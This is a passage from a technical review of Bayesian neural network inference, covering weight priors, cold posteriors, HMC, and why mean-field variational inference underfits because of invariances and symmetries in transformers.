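The matched prior improved VI's score on MNIST by 27%, but only from worse than uniform guessing to roughly equal to it (−2.32 versus −2.30).

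The other variational families support this reading of the percentages. The Laplace family started at −3.49 and gained 33.31%, the logistic family started at −3.39 and gained 31.36%, and the Student family started at −3.18 and gained 26.94%. All three ended between −2.32 and −2.33, about the value for uniform guessing, which would be a strange coincidence if the percentages referred to some other score. The Cauchy family was the only exception, ending at a worse score of −2.49.

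The first series provides the strongest evidence that the prior is at fault, since the matched prior closed over a third of the gap to MLE. On the second series, it closed about a ninth. On tagging, the new prior closed 0.02 of a gap of about 14.

The improvements were also less systematic than the workshop paper suggests. In three further series that Cinquin reports in his thesis, the matched priors made Gaussian VI worse on two, by 2.66% and 9.06%, and better on the third, by 9.78%. He also repeated the tests of whether entropy separates ambiguous or unfamiliar inputs from ordinary ones. For Gaussian VI, the matched priors lowered the score on ambiguous sentences by 3.26% and changed both image scores by less than 1%. Neither the paper nor the thesis gives accuracy or calibration error under the new priors.

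Some of the matched priors are so narrow that they nearly disable the layer they apply to. For the attention weights in the second block of the MNIST network, Cinquin lists a Student's t with 26 degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.0002. Under that prior, moving a single weight from 0 to 0.1 lowers the log prior density by about 124 nats. Going from uniform guessing to perfect predictions on all 48,000 training images would raise the log likelihood by only about 110,000 nats, which would offset fewer than 900 such moves.

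It is also hard to see how these widths came from trained weights. Cinquin describes using Glorot initialisation, which would start a 32-by-32 matrix with a standard deviation of about 0.18. Either training shrank the weights almost a thousandfold, or the listed numbers don't mean what the thesis's notation implies. The experiment therefore shows that these priors did not fix VI, but it is weaker evidence about what a well-chosen prior could do.

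### Uniform predictions before training

Cinquin and colleagues also judged the priors by the predictions they imply before any training. They drew weights from each prior, ran the MNIST training images through the network, and computed the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, −Σ p ln p. This is the prior predictive entropy. With ten classes it can be at most ln 10, or about 2.3, which it reaches when all classes are equally likely. (They give the unit as bits, but it must be nats. The maximum in bits is 3.32, and 2.3 bits would correspond to about five equally likely classes.)

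The entropies ranged from about 1 to 2.3 under the original priors but clustered tightly around 2.3 under the matched priors. Cinquin and colleagues call the tight clustering desirable, because a model that has not been trained on any labels should be highly uncertain about every image.

However, high entropy is easy to get. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024) drew weights for ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, from Gaussian priors of different widths. As the width shrinks, the weights and logits approach zero and the predictions become uniform. A prior that fixed every weight at zero would have the ideal entropy, but the network could never learn anything. The narrow widths in Cinquin's list may explain much of the clustering at 2.3.

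A prior's average prediction can also look uncertain when the individual networks drawn from it are confident. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, drew ResNet-20 weights from a standard Gaussian and applied each network to the CIFAR-10 training images. A typical draw put most of its probability on the same few classes for every image. Different draws preferred different classes, so the average over 100 of them was close to uniform. A prior needs to favor functions that respond to the input in a plausible way, and the entropy of the predictions does not measure whether it does.

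A more confident prior also does not produce a more confident posterior. When Marek and colleagues widened the Gaussian prior, networks drawn from it became more confident, but the posterior's confidence on the training images hardly changed and stayed low throughout. They could raise it to 99% only by artificially sharpening the posterior, which worked even with a prior whose predictions were nearly uniform.

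### The cold posterior effect

This sharpening, called tempering, has a literature of its own, because it suggests that the correct posterior may itself be a poor target. With L(w) = −ln p(D | w) − ln p(w) as before, the tempered posterior is

p_T(w | D) ∝ ( p(D | w) p(w) )^(1/T) = e^(−L(w)/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. A "cold" posterior has T below 1 and concentrates on the weights with the lowest loss. A setting of the weights with a loss one nat lower than another's is 2.7 times as probable at T = 1 and about 22,000 times as probable at T = 0.1. In effect, setting T = 0.1 is like counting every training example ten times. This temperature acts on the distribution over weights, unlike the one in temperature scaling.

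Wenzel and colleagues sampled from such posteriors with a Markov chain method that adds noise to gradient steps. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, averaging over samples at T = 1 gave worse predictions than a single network trained by SGD. Below T = 0.1, accuracy and negative log-likelihood (NLL) improved greatly, and calibration also improved. Even at T = 0.0001, the average beat the single network. They found the same pattern when a small recurrent network, a CNN-LSTM, classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, with the best temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

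In variational methods, the close equivalent of lowering the temperature T is to multiply the KL penalty in the ELBO by a number below 1. Wenzel and colleagues list earlier papers that used factors from 1/2 down to 0.00001, and say they knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well at T = 1. Cinquin and colleagues trained their transformers with the full penalty, so they were targeting the kind of posterior that other researchers had been avoiding.

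### Priors, curated labels and data augmentation

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior was making the true posterior predict badly. They tried Gaussian priors with several variances on ResNet-20, and cold posteriors predicted better than the true posterior under all of them. In simpler networks, the advantage of cold posteriors grew with depth and width.

*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (Noci, Roth and colleagues, 2021) tested the suspicion that the prior is bad by changing the amount of training data. The log-likelihood in L(w) is a sum over training examples, but the log prior enters only once, so the prior has more influence when there are fewer examples. If the prior is bad, the cold posterior effect should get stronger as the training set shrinks, and it did. This is a concern for networks with about as many weights as training examples.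 Cinquin's vision transformer was close to that, with a little over half as many weights as training images.

Laurence Aitchison offers a second explanation, based on how people build benchmark datasets. Suppose a dataset keeps an image only if S labellers independently agree on its label. If one labeller would give label y with probability p, the probability that all S do so is p^S. The log-likelihood should then count S times, which is equivalent to cooling the likelihood to T = 1/S, or about one third with three labellers. Noci and colleagues produced a cold posterior effect by simulating this selection, but found none on a real curated dataset. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), a theoretical paper, also treats curation as only a partial explanation.

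Data augmentation is a third possible cause. Image classifiers usually train on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each picture, and researchers have not agreed on how to count these copies in the likelihood. Marek and colleagues cite work showing that the usual implementation gives the training data too little weight, which a cold posterior corrects. When Noci and colleagues turned augmentation off, the cold posterior effect disappeared from Wenzel and colleagues' ResNet-20. But augmentation cannot explain the result on film reviews, because that experiment didn't use it.

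Noci and colleagues concluded that each of these causes can produce the effect alone and that no simple fix is likely. The effect can also occur without bad sampling. They cite an example in Gaussian process regression, where the posterior has an exact formula, and a cold posterior still predicts better because the model assumes too much noise in the data. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that, whatever the cause, a cold posterior can help only if the ordinary posterior underfits.

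Augmentation is an unlikely cause for the small transformers, because Cinquin and colleagues list none in their training details. It is more plausible that the likelihood assumes too much label noise. MNIST labels are nearly all correct, but the standard classification likelihood has no parameter for setting the noise level.

### Sampling the posterior almost exactly

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tried to remove as much approximation error as possible in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the current weights as the position of a particle moving over the surface L(w). The algorithm gives the particle a random push, follows its path through many small steps using gradients from the full training set, then accepts or rejects the end point to correct for numerical error. As the run gets longer, the distribution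 of the samples converges to the true posterior.

The computation ran on 512 of Google's TPU devices. Each CIFAR-10 sample took about 70,000 gradient steps, and the three chains together took as much computation as more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training. The networks were a ResNet-20 and the CNN-LSTM, neither of them a transformer, and both had plain Gaussian priors.

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, corrupted CIFAR-10 |
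|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Single SGD network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field VI | 86.5% | 75.4% |

Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC at T = 1 beat every baseline in accuracy and log-likelihood on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and IMDB. On IMDB, T = 1 also gave better accuracy and log-likelihood than any other temperature they tried, though slightly colder posteriors had a lower ECE. They attribute the cold posterior effect largely to data augmentation, and used Wenzel and colleagues' code to show that the effect disappeared on CIFAR-10 when augmentation was turned off.

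Data augmentation can't explain why their IMDB result conflicts with the earlier one, since neither group augmented the reviews. The prior variance was 1/40 in the HMC study and 1 in the study by Wenzel and colleagues. The samplers also differed, so this doesn't prove that the narrower prior caused the different result.

HMC's advantage over SGD also depends on leaving out data augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-20, trained with flips and crops, reached 92.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.6% for HMC. The two networks differed in some details, and HMC used only 40,960 of the 50,000 training images. Still, the near-exact inference of HMC may not beat SGD with augmentation, which is how people usually train these networks.

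The results on uncertainty were mixed. The single SGD network was very overconfident and had the worst ECE on the image datasets. HMC was underconfident, and the ensemble and mean-field VI were the best calibrated on CIFAR-10. HMC was slightly better than the ensemble at recognising images from other datasets, with an AUROC of 0.857 against 0.853 for CIFAR-100 and 0.881 against 0.853 for photographs of house numbers. On corrupted test images, where Bayesian averaging should be most useful, HMC had the lowest accuracy in the table. Colder posteriors were more robust to the corruption.

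These experiments give little evidence that the main problem is the shape of the weight prior. On IMDB, replacing the Gaussian prior with a heavier-tailed logistic one raised accuracy from 86.6% to 86.9% and lowered NLL from 0.311 to 0.304. A wide range of Gaussian widths worked, and all those tested beat SGD. Priors that were too narrow hurt performance more than priors that were too wide. Cinquin and colleagues, by contrast, found that VI on transformers depended critically on prior width. The architecture may explain this sensitivity, but so may the mean-field approximation, which penalizes each weight separately.

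### Did the chains reach the whole posterior?

All of this assumes that HMC sampled the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues checked this using R-hat, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within each chain and is close to 1 when the chains agree. R-hat was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. For the weights, most R-hat values were small but some were very large, so the chains were exploring different regions of weight space.

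An online post, *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, argues that the HMC results of Izmailov and colleagues are invalid because the chains may not spend the right share of time in each region of weight space. Simple functions that generalise well may occupy much larger regions than complicated ones, so such chains would give too much weight to the small regions. The post uses this to explain why HMC generalised worse than SGD, but Izmailov and colleagues reported that HMC generalised better on ordinary test data and worse only on corrupted images.

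The objection still has some force. Agreement between the chains' predictions is reassuring, but it cannot rule out a bias that all the chains share. Some of the disagreement in the weights is harmless, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its predictions. A chain therefore doesn't need to visit every ordering. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee convergence in such a model. Their samples are the best available evidence about these two posteriors, but how closely a transformer's posterior resembles them is unknown.

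### Priors over functions

If the functions are what matter, one option is to place the prior on the network's predictions directly. For classification, the natural choice is a Dirichlet distribution, whose log density for predicted probabilities p_1 to p_K is, up to a constant,

Σ_k (α − 1) ln p_k

The prior favours confident predictions when α is below 1 and cautious ones when α is above 1. For two classes and α = 0.5, the prediction (0.99, 0.01) has about five times the density of (0.5, 0.5). An α below 1 expresses the assumption that the labels contain little noise, without favouring any class. The standard likelihood has no parameter for label noise, so the prior supplies this information.

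Marek and colleagues show that the obvious implementation leaves no valid posterior to sample. Its density grows without limit as any class probability p_k approaches zero. That is acceptable for a distribution over probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, but weights are unbounded, and the integral over them diverges. Their remedy, DirClip, caps the density. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, it nearly matched the accuracy of a cold posterior while keeping T = 1 and the ordinary likelihood. Training could still become unstable where the prior's gradient outweighed the likelihood's, and they found that starting from a trained network helped.

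They constructed a second prior that approximates a cold likelihood more closely as the temperature falls. This prior has so many local maxima that sampling from it directly is almost impossible, but it gives a justification for cold posteriors, which approximate the result of a legitimate prior belief that the labels are clean.

DirClip is the clearest case here of a new prior repairing a posterior that underfits. Marek and colleagues demonstrated this on a ResNet-20, using Markov chain sampling. Mean-field inference would still have to find weights that satisfy such a prior while adding independent noise to each weight.

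## Why independent weights make variational inference underfit

A better prior changes the target posterior, but how closely VI can approximate that posterior depends on the family of distributions it searches. The mean-field family gives every weight independent noise, so errors in different weights add up when they should cancel. This problem already appears in a linear model with a single observation, which is simple enough to solve exactly.

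### One observation of a sum

If D independent weights each have a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1/D, their sum has a prior variance of 1 for any D. Wide network layers use the same scaling to stop a unit's input from growing with the width. Precisions (inverse variances) add, so after one observation of the sum with Gaussian noise of variance 0.01, the exact posterior variance of the sum is 1/(1 + 100) = 0.0099 for every D.

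The observation depends only on the sum of the weights, so raising one weight and lowering another by the same amount doesn't change the fit. The posterior therefore leaves each weight almost as uncertain as before but makes the weights slightly negatively correlated. At D = 100, the variance of a single weight falls only from 0.0100 to 0.0099, and the correlation between any two weights is −0.01. These small correlations have a large combined effect because there are 4,950 pairs. The individual variances contribute 0.99 to the variance of the sum and the covariances contribute −0.98, leaving 0.0099.

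Correlations this small are easy to miss. Cinquin and colleagues looked for covariances between weights in 900 trained networks. With that many networks, the standard error of an estimated correlation is about 0.033, more than three times the correlation that accounts for the whole effect in this example.

To see what mean-field VI does, write the exact posterior as a Gaussian with mean m and precision matrix Λ, the inverse of its covariance. For an approximation q with independent weights of means μ_i and variances v_i,

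KL(q ‖ p) = ½ ( Σ_i Λ_ii v_i − Σ_i ln v_i + (μ − m)ᵀ Λ (μ − m) ) + constant

The off-diagonal entries of Λ appear only in the last term, which vanishes at μ = m. Setting the derivative with respect to v_i to zero gives v_i = 1/Λ_ii. Mean-field VI matches the diagonal of the precision matrix, so each weight gets the variance it would have if we knew all the others exactly. In the example, Λ has D + 100 in each diagonal entry and 100 everywhere else, so v_i = 1/(D + 100), and the sum of D independent weights has variance D/(D + 100).

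| Number of weights D | Exact variance of the sum | Mean-field variance of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 10 | 0.0099 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.0099 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

With 10,000 weights, the approximate posterior leaves about as much uncertainty about the sum as the prior did. Mean-field VI shows its reputed overconfidence here only for single weights. At D = 100, it gives each weight about half the correct variance, but it gives the sum about fifty times the correct variance.

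If the observed value is 1, the posterior mean of the sum is 0.99 under both the exact posterior and the independent approximation, so predictions from the means alone are equally good. But at D = 10,000, samples from the independent approximation scatter around 0.99 with a standard deviation of about 1. This noise lowers the expected log-likelihood by 49.5 nats, compared with 0.5 for the exact posterior. This is underfitting in the Bayesian sense. In a deep network, the noise also passes through nonlinear functions on its way to the output, which can shift the average prediction as well.

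### Why training doesn't narrow the noise

The mean-field family does contain a good approximation here. If every weight had a variance of 1/(101D), the sum would have exactly the right variance. But the ELBO penalizes each weight whose variance is smaller than under the prior. Narrowing one weight's variance 101-fold adds a penalty of 1.81 nats, so narrowing 10,000 of them adds about 18,100 nats, while improving the fit by 49 nats compared with leaving them all at the prior. The exact posterior achieves the same fit with a total penalty of 1.81 nats, because it narrows in only one direction.

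This calculation helps explain why Cinquin et al. and Xue et al. got better results with fewer uncertain weights. If 100 of the 10,000 weights are uncertain and the others stay fixed at their posterior means, the mean-field variance of the sum is 100/10,100, or 0.0099.

Reducing the KL penalty also works in the example, where multiplying it by 1/D gives the sum exactly the right variance. This may partly explain why so many earlier papers multiplied the penalty by factors far below 1.

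More data help too. With n observations of the same sum, the mean-field variance is D/(D + 100n). For D = 10,000 weights, this is 0.5 after 100 observations and 0.0099 after 10,000. The last value is still far above the exact one, but it does little damage to predictions. Varied data also help, because if the observations determined each weight separately, Λ would be diagonal and the mean-field answer would be exact. The problem is worst when a model has many more weights than its data can determine, so it is consistent with the later success of mean-field training on GPT-2.

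### Wide networks that ignore the data

*Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for one class of networks and any fixed dataset, the predictions of the optimal mean-field posterior converge to those of the prior as the width goes to infinity. The proof covers fully connected networks of any depth with a standard Gaussian prior on the weights and a Gaussian likelihood with fixed noise. The activation function must have a bounded slope and be odd, meaning φ(−z) = −φ(z), as tanh is. A bias added to the output can still learn the average of the targets. The exact posterior of the same networks converges to a Gaussian process that does fit the data.

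With one hidden layer of M units, the network computes

f(x) = (1/√M) Σ_k a_k φ(b_k · x)

where b_k holds the incoming weights of unit k and a_k is its outgoing weight. The argument then runs as follows.

1. Because the weights are independent, the average of each term is the average of a_k times the average of φ(b_k · x). If b_k is centred on zero, the positive and negative values of an odd φ cancel and the second average is zero. The network can predict something on average only if the means of both layers move away from zero.
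2. The KL penalty includes half the sum of the squared means. This limits both movements, and the average prediction is at most a constant times KL/√M.
3. The prior itself belongs to the mean-field family and pays no penalty. The optimal posterior therefore never pays more than the improvement in fit over the prior, and for a fixed dataset that improvement has a ceiling that doesn't depend on M.
4. A bounded penalty divided by √M goes to zero, and the average prediction goes with it. A similar bound covers the variance. Once the predictions match the prior's, there is no improvement in fit left to pay for, so the KL term itself falls to zero.

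The exact posterior avoids this through correlations between weights in different layers. It can make a positive outgoing weight more likely when a unit's random incoming weights make its output rise with x, and a negative one more likely when they make it fall. An approximation with independent weights can't represent these correlations.

The theorem describes the optimum, so a better optimiser would not help. The chance accuracy on MNIST in the 2021 experiments is a different case, because training there apparently stopped well short of the best available solution. An earlier workshop paper, *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2021), also reports that starting from very small variances, or from means pretrained to fit the data, made little difference.

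Coker and colleagues confirmed the effect in small experiments. They trained networks with one hidden layer on two points with targets −1 and +1. With more than about 1,000 hidden units, the mean prediction was within roughly 0.01 of the prior mean, which is zero everywhere. On two small real regression datasets, tanh networks had higher test error as they got wider.

The theorem does not carry over to all activations. For ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero, and for other functions that aren't odd, the posterior can change the average prediction while staying close to the prior. If every incoming weight stays at its prior and the mean of every outgoing weight shifts by 1/√M, the KL divergence from the prior is half a nat at any width, and the average prediction becomes the average output of a hidden unit. That average is zero for an odd function but varies with x for ReLU. Coker and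 colleagues used this to construct a dataset on which the optimal ReLU posterior does not return to the prior. On other datasets, some wide ReLU networks moved towards the prior and others didn't, but the fit got worse with width in every case.

The theorem doesn't cover transformers, because most use ReLU or smooth variants of it in their feed-forward layers and the proof doesn't treat attention or normalisation. The guarantee is also very loose, since it requires the width to grow faster than N^(L+1) for N training examples and L hidden layers. With one hidden layer and the 48,000 training images of the MNIST experiment, N^(L+1) is about 2.3 billion. The collapse on two points came at far smaller widths than the bounds require, so the theorem is better evidence that the tendency exists than of the width at which it becomes serious.

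### The invariance gap

*On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues, 2022) traces the same collapse to invariances, which are changes to the weights that leave the likelihood unchanged. In the sum example, any change that preserves the sum is an invariance.

They compare two approximate posteriors with a common starting point, a Gaussian with independent weights that approximates the likelihood around one good setting. Multiplying this by the prior gives an ordinary mean-field posterior, q_0. Averaging it over all equivalent settings first, and then multiplying by the prior, gives a posterior q_mix that respects the invariance. Under conditions that hold for shifts like those above and for reordering hidden units, samples from the two fit the data equally well on average. Their ELBOs nevertheless differ:

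ELBO(q_mix) − ELBO(q_0) = KL(q_0 ‖ q_mix)

This difference is the invariance gap. It is zero when q_0 equals the prior, because q_mix then equals the prior too. Maximising the ordinary ELBO therefore favours approximations close to the prior, even when a more informative q_0 would predict better.

Kurle and colleagues solve the same sum-of-weights model with a different scaling. For the q_0 that predicts correctly, their formula gives a gap of 1.81(D − 1) nats. This equals the surplus computed above, because q_0 incurs 1.81 nats for each of the D weights, while the exact posterior incurs 1.81 nats only once. (Their printed solution for the mean-field optimum also implies that the mean prediction shrinks towards the prior as D grows, but minimising the divergence directly keeps the mean correct.) If training subtracts the gap, the optimal q_0 still has independent weights, and its predictions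 match the exact posterior's.

Neural networks have similar invariances in every layer. A unit's output depends on its incoming weights only through their dot product with its inputs, so for a single input, any weight change orthogonal to that input leaves the output unchanged. For a whole dataset, the change must be orthogonal to every input, and varied data leave fewer such directions. Kurle and colleagues had no efficient way to compute the gap for layered networks and ran no experiments on them, so the size of the effect in a trained network is an open question.

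### Many equivalent copies of one network

Reordering the hidden units within a layer also leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of h units has h! orderings, so every good solution has many copies elsewhere in weight space.

VI can fail to settle on one copy, even though one is enough because all the copies make the same predictions. This is surprising because VI minimises KL(q ‖ p), which heavily penalises placing probability where the posterior has almost none. In *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024) fitted a single Gaussian to an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 1, starting the fit exactly on one of the two. When the centres were less than about 5 apart, the fitted Gaussian moved to the midpoint and widened. It stayed with one of them only when the centres were farther apart.

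Averaging the weights of two equivalent networks can give a useless network. Gelberg and colleagues fitted the function ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x) to data from α|x|. The solutions for (w₁, w₂) are (α, −α) and (−α, α), and halfway between them is (0, 0), which predicts zero everywhere. Mean-field VI settled between the two solutions. At α = 0.2, its test error was 0.18, against 0.12 for a version trained to account for the symmetry, but this difference is smaller than either standard deviation over ten runs (0.19 and 0.16). The error was no larger because the average prediction of networks sampled around (0, 0) is still proportional to |x|, even though each sampled network is wrong.

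Gelberg and colleagues also prove that in a network with one hidden layer, the nearest copy gets closer, relative to the overall size of the weights, as the layer widens. Their bound is proportional to the number of inputs plus outputs divided by the logarithm of the width. For MNIST the numerator is 794 and the logarithm of any realistic width is below 20, so the bound is uninformative there unless its unstated constant is tiny. Distance relative to the size of the weights is also the wrong measure, because the threshold in their experiment scaled with the standard deviation of the two Gaussians. If the units of a feed-forward layer in a transformer of width 32 resembled independent draws from the prior, swapping two of them would move the weights by about 16 prior standard deviations. A Gaussian should easily stay on one copy at that distance.

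Their remedy lets us bound the effect. They keep the mean-field samples but train on the ELBO of the average over all orderings. This adds a term to the ordinary ELBO that lies between zero and the logarithm of the number of orderings. For 30 hidden units the limit is 75 nats. For two feed-forward layers of 128 units, a plausible size for the small vision transformer of 2021, it is just under 1,000 nats. Going from uniform guesses to perfect predictions on the training images would have raised the log-likelihood by 110,000 nats, so reordering can't account for a failure of that size. The measured benefit was also small. On MNIST, accounting for the orderings raised accuracy from 95.43% to 95.55% at 30 hidden units and by less at smaller widths.

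### Continuous symmetries in attention

Attention has a larger kind of symmetry, which follows from a rule in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (Lim, Putterman and colleagues, 2024). If applying a matrix A before a layer's nonlinear function is the same as applying a matrix B after it, then multiplying the weights before the function by A and the weights after it by the inverse of B leaves the network's output unchanged. Few matrices meet this condition for an ordinary activation function, but every invertible matrix meets it between the query and key matrices, because no nonlinear function separates them. None of the papers discussed here works out the consequences for attention, but the calculation is short.

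Let x and x′ be the vectors of two tokens, written as rows, and let W_Q and W_K be one head's query and key matrices. The attention score, before scaling, is x W_Q W_Kᵀ x′ᵀ. Replace W_Q by W_Q M and W_K by W_K (M⁻¹)ᵀ, where M is any invertible matrix. The product becomes

W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

and every score, for every possible input, is unchanged. For a head of dimension 64, M has 64² = 4,096 free entries, so each setting of the two matrices belongs to a 4,096-dimensional family of equivalent settings. The prior removes some of this freedom. An isotropic Gaussian prior depends only on the sum of the squared weights, which most choices of M change. Doubling the queries and halving the keys, for instance, makes a balanced pair of matrices less probable. Only rotations and reflections always preserve the prior, and they form a family of 64 × 63/2 = 2,016 dimensions. The value and output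 matrices of the head have the same symmetry, with another 4,096 and 2,016 dimensions.

The exact posterior gives equal density to all rotated versions of a head. One of these rotations flips the sign of every query and key weight, so the posterior mean of each of these weights is zero. A mean-field posterior can't spread along the rotations, because a rotation changes many weights together, and independent noise wide enough to cover the rotations also changes the attention scores. The mean-field posterior must either stay narrow around one version, which adds a KL penalty for every weight, or center the weights on zero, where the scores average to zero and the head attends to all tokens about equally. Rotations satisfy the conditions that Kurle and colleagues set for their formula, so the invariance gap also applies to them.

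The effect should depend on the size of the model. In a transformer of width 768 with 64-dimensional heads, the rotations account for about 2% of the dimensions of the attention weights. The tagging and MNIST networks in the 2021 experiments had a single head and a width of 32. If the head was as wide as the network, as is usual with one head, the share was about 24%. Attention symmetries may therefore have hurt those networks much more than they would hurt a large one. Many current language models also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on the token's position. This rules out most choices of M for the query and key matrices. These arguments are algebraic, and experiments would be needed to measure how much of the underfitting the symmetries explain.

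### Whether depth makes independent weights adequate

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) defend the mean-field family in *Liberty or Depth*. According to Kurle and colleagues' summary of the result, a network with at least two hidden layers and independent weights can approximate any posterior distribution over its outputs as closely as desired. Depth helps because multiplying two random matrices can produce correlated entries even when the entries of each matrix are independent, so the layers of a deep network could together produce correlations that its weights lack.

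The two results are compatible, even though the theorem on wide networks holds at any depth, because Farquhar and colleagues show that a good mean-field posterior exists, and Coker and colleagues show that maximising the ELBO selects a different one. In the example of the sum, a mean-field posterior with exactly the right variance exists for every D, but for large D the ELBO is higher for one close to the prior. Depth enlarges the set of available predictions, but every weight still adds to the KL penalty. The best argument for keeping independent weights therefore supports changing the training objective, either by subtracting the invariance gap or, more crudely, by reducing the KL penalty.

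### Networks built without symmetries

If symmetries cause underfitting, VI should work better on networks without them. Lim and colleagues built such networks by fixing a few randomly chosen entries in each row of a weight matrix at random constants, much larger than typical weights, and training the rest. Each row has a different pattern of fixed entries, so the units can no longer swap weights. They trained ten copies of each network for 50 epochs, using a Gaussian posterior somewhat more flexible than mean-field, with a diagonal plus low-rank covariance.

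| Network and dataset | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, asymmetric | ECE, standard | ECE, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 8 layers, CIFAR-10 | 56.4% | 57.1% | 0.039 | 0.042 |
| Fully connected, 16 layers, CIFAR-10 | 13.5% | 55.2% | 0.026 | 0.045 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 82.0% | 81.9% | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 75.7% | 77.4% | 0.052 | 0.049 |
| ResNet-20 with batch normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 56.8% | 58.4% | 0.078 | 0.076 |
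| ResNet-20 with layer normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 50.0% | 51.2% | 0.090 | 0.086 |

The standard version of the 16-layer network barely learned, with a test loss of 2.28, close to the 2.30 of uniform guessing. Yet it has the lowest calibration error in the table. In the other cases, accuracy gains ranged from zero to 1.7 percentage points, and the differences in ECE were smaller than their standard deviations over the ten runs.

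Something other than the removal of symmetries may have kept the deep network from failing. The fixed entries carry no noise, and their large values may help signals pass through 16 layers. Either effect would make training easier regardless of the posterior's shape.

Rochussen's experiment in *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) helps to separate the two explanations. He used mean-field VI to train networks with two hidden layers of 50 units on a small dataset of buildings' energy efficiency. Fixing weights in a pattern that breaks the symmetry lowered the test error from 0.115 to 0.076 and raised the log predictive density from 0.68 to 1.03. Fixing the same number of weights at random positions gave 0.096 and 0.88, so about half of the improvement came without deliberate symmetry breaking. That half may not come entirely from having fewer noisy weights,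 because random positions can break some symmetries by accident. Rochussen writes that all six of his structured schemes improved on plain mean-field VI, but in his results one of them, setting a small number of weights to zero, made both scores slightly worse.

Lim and colleagues describe how their method would extend to transformers but didn't train any with variational inference. Their extension fixes connections between channels so that units are no longer interchangeable. A test on attention would also need to remove the continuous family of query and key matrices that produce the same attention scores.

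### Letting the weights vary together

The more direct remedy is to give up independence. *VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) does this with a covariance matrix that needs only two learned numbers. At the current weights, it splits weight space into directions that, to first order, leave the loss on every training example unchanged, and the remaining directions, which change it. It learns one standard deviation for each group, shared by all the directions in that group.

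In the sum example, this family contains the exact posterior for every D, with variance 1/(101D) along the single direction that changes the sum and 1/D along all the others. These two variances are enough, even though 10,000 separate variances for the individual weights fail, because they can reduce the noise in that one direction without reducing it in the others.

To draw a sample, the method generates independent noise for all the weights and solves a least-squares problem to find the part that doesn't affect the training losses. It then scales that part and the rest separately and adds both to the means. The split depends on the means, so recalculating it fully at each step would be too slow. Fadel and colleagues instead update the noise from one batch of data to the next, mixing in some fresh randomness each time.

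They compared the result with an ordinary MAP network and with IVON, the mean-field optimiser that Wieczorek and colleagues used on a small vision transformer. All the networks were convolutional. The largest, for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, had 21.7 million parameters.

| Dataset | NLL, MAP | NLL, IVON | NLL, VIKING | Accuracy, MAP | Accuracy, IVON | Accuracy, VIKING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
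| MNIST | 0.070 | 0.043 | 0.055 | 98.6% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.410 | 0.335 | 0.332 | 88.3% | 89.7% | 90.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.201 | 0.302 | 0.177 | 94.7% | 94.3% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.536 | 0.817 | 0.407 | 82.4% | 83.5% | 87.7% |
| Imagenette | 0.481 | 0.656 | 0.403 | 85.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% |

On the three harder datasets, IVON had a worse NLL than the MAP network, while VIKING had a better one. IVON was also underconfident on these datasets. On CIFAR-10, its average confidence was 76% and its accuracy was 84%, as one would expect from weight noise that is too wide. Fadel and colleagues found that IVON had learned almost the same variance for every weight, so the noise depended little on which weights the data had determined.

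VIKING has a lower calibration error on CIFAR-10, at 0.041 against 0.086 for IVON and 0.075 for MAP, while IVON has a lower one on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Imagenette. These figures may be unreliable, because some are impossible under the standard definition of expected calibration error (ECE). The MAP network on MNIST has 98.6% accuracy and 99.6% average confidence, so its ECE can be at most 0.018, but the published value is 0.247. The calculation may have ignored how many predictions fell into each bin. The NLL results don't have this problem.

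A last-layer Laplace approximation did as well as VIKING on CIFAR-10 with far less computation, reaching 89.4% accuracy and an NLL of 0.406, so the gain there did not require correlated noise. The main comparison also includes no temperature-scaled network, and temperature scaling might have closed much of the NLL gap for an underconfident method like IVON. VIKING needs several extra backward passes for each sample, and Fadel and colleagues tested it on image models without attention. IVON's poor results may partly reflect its settings, since Fadel and colleagues describe mean-field methods as sensitive to hyperparameters, and IVON's weight noise did little harm to Wieczorek and colleagues' vision transformer.

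## How the Laplace approximation goes wrong

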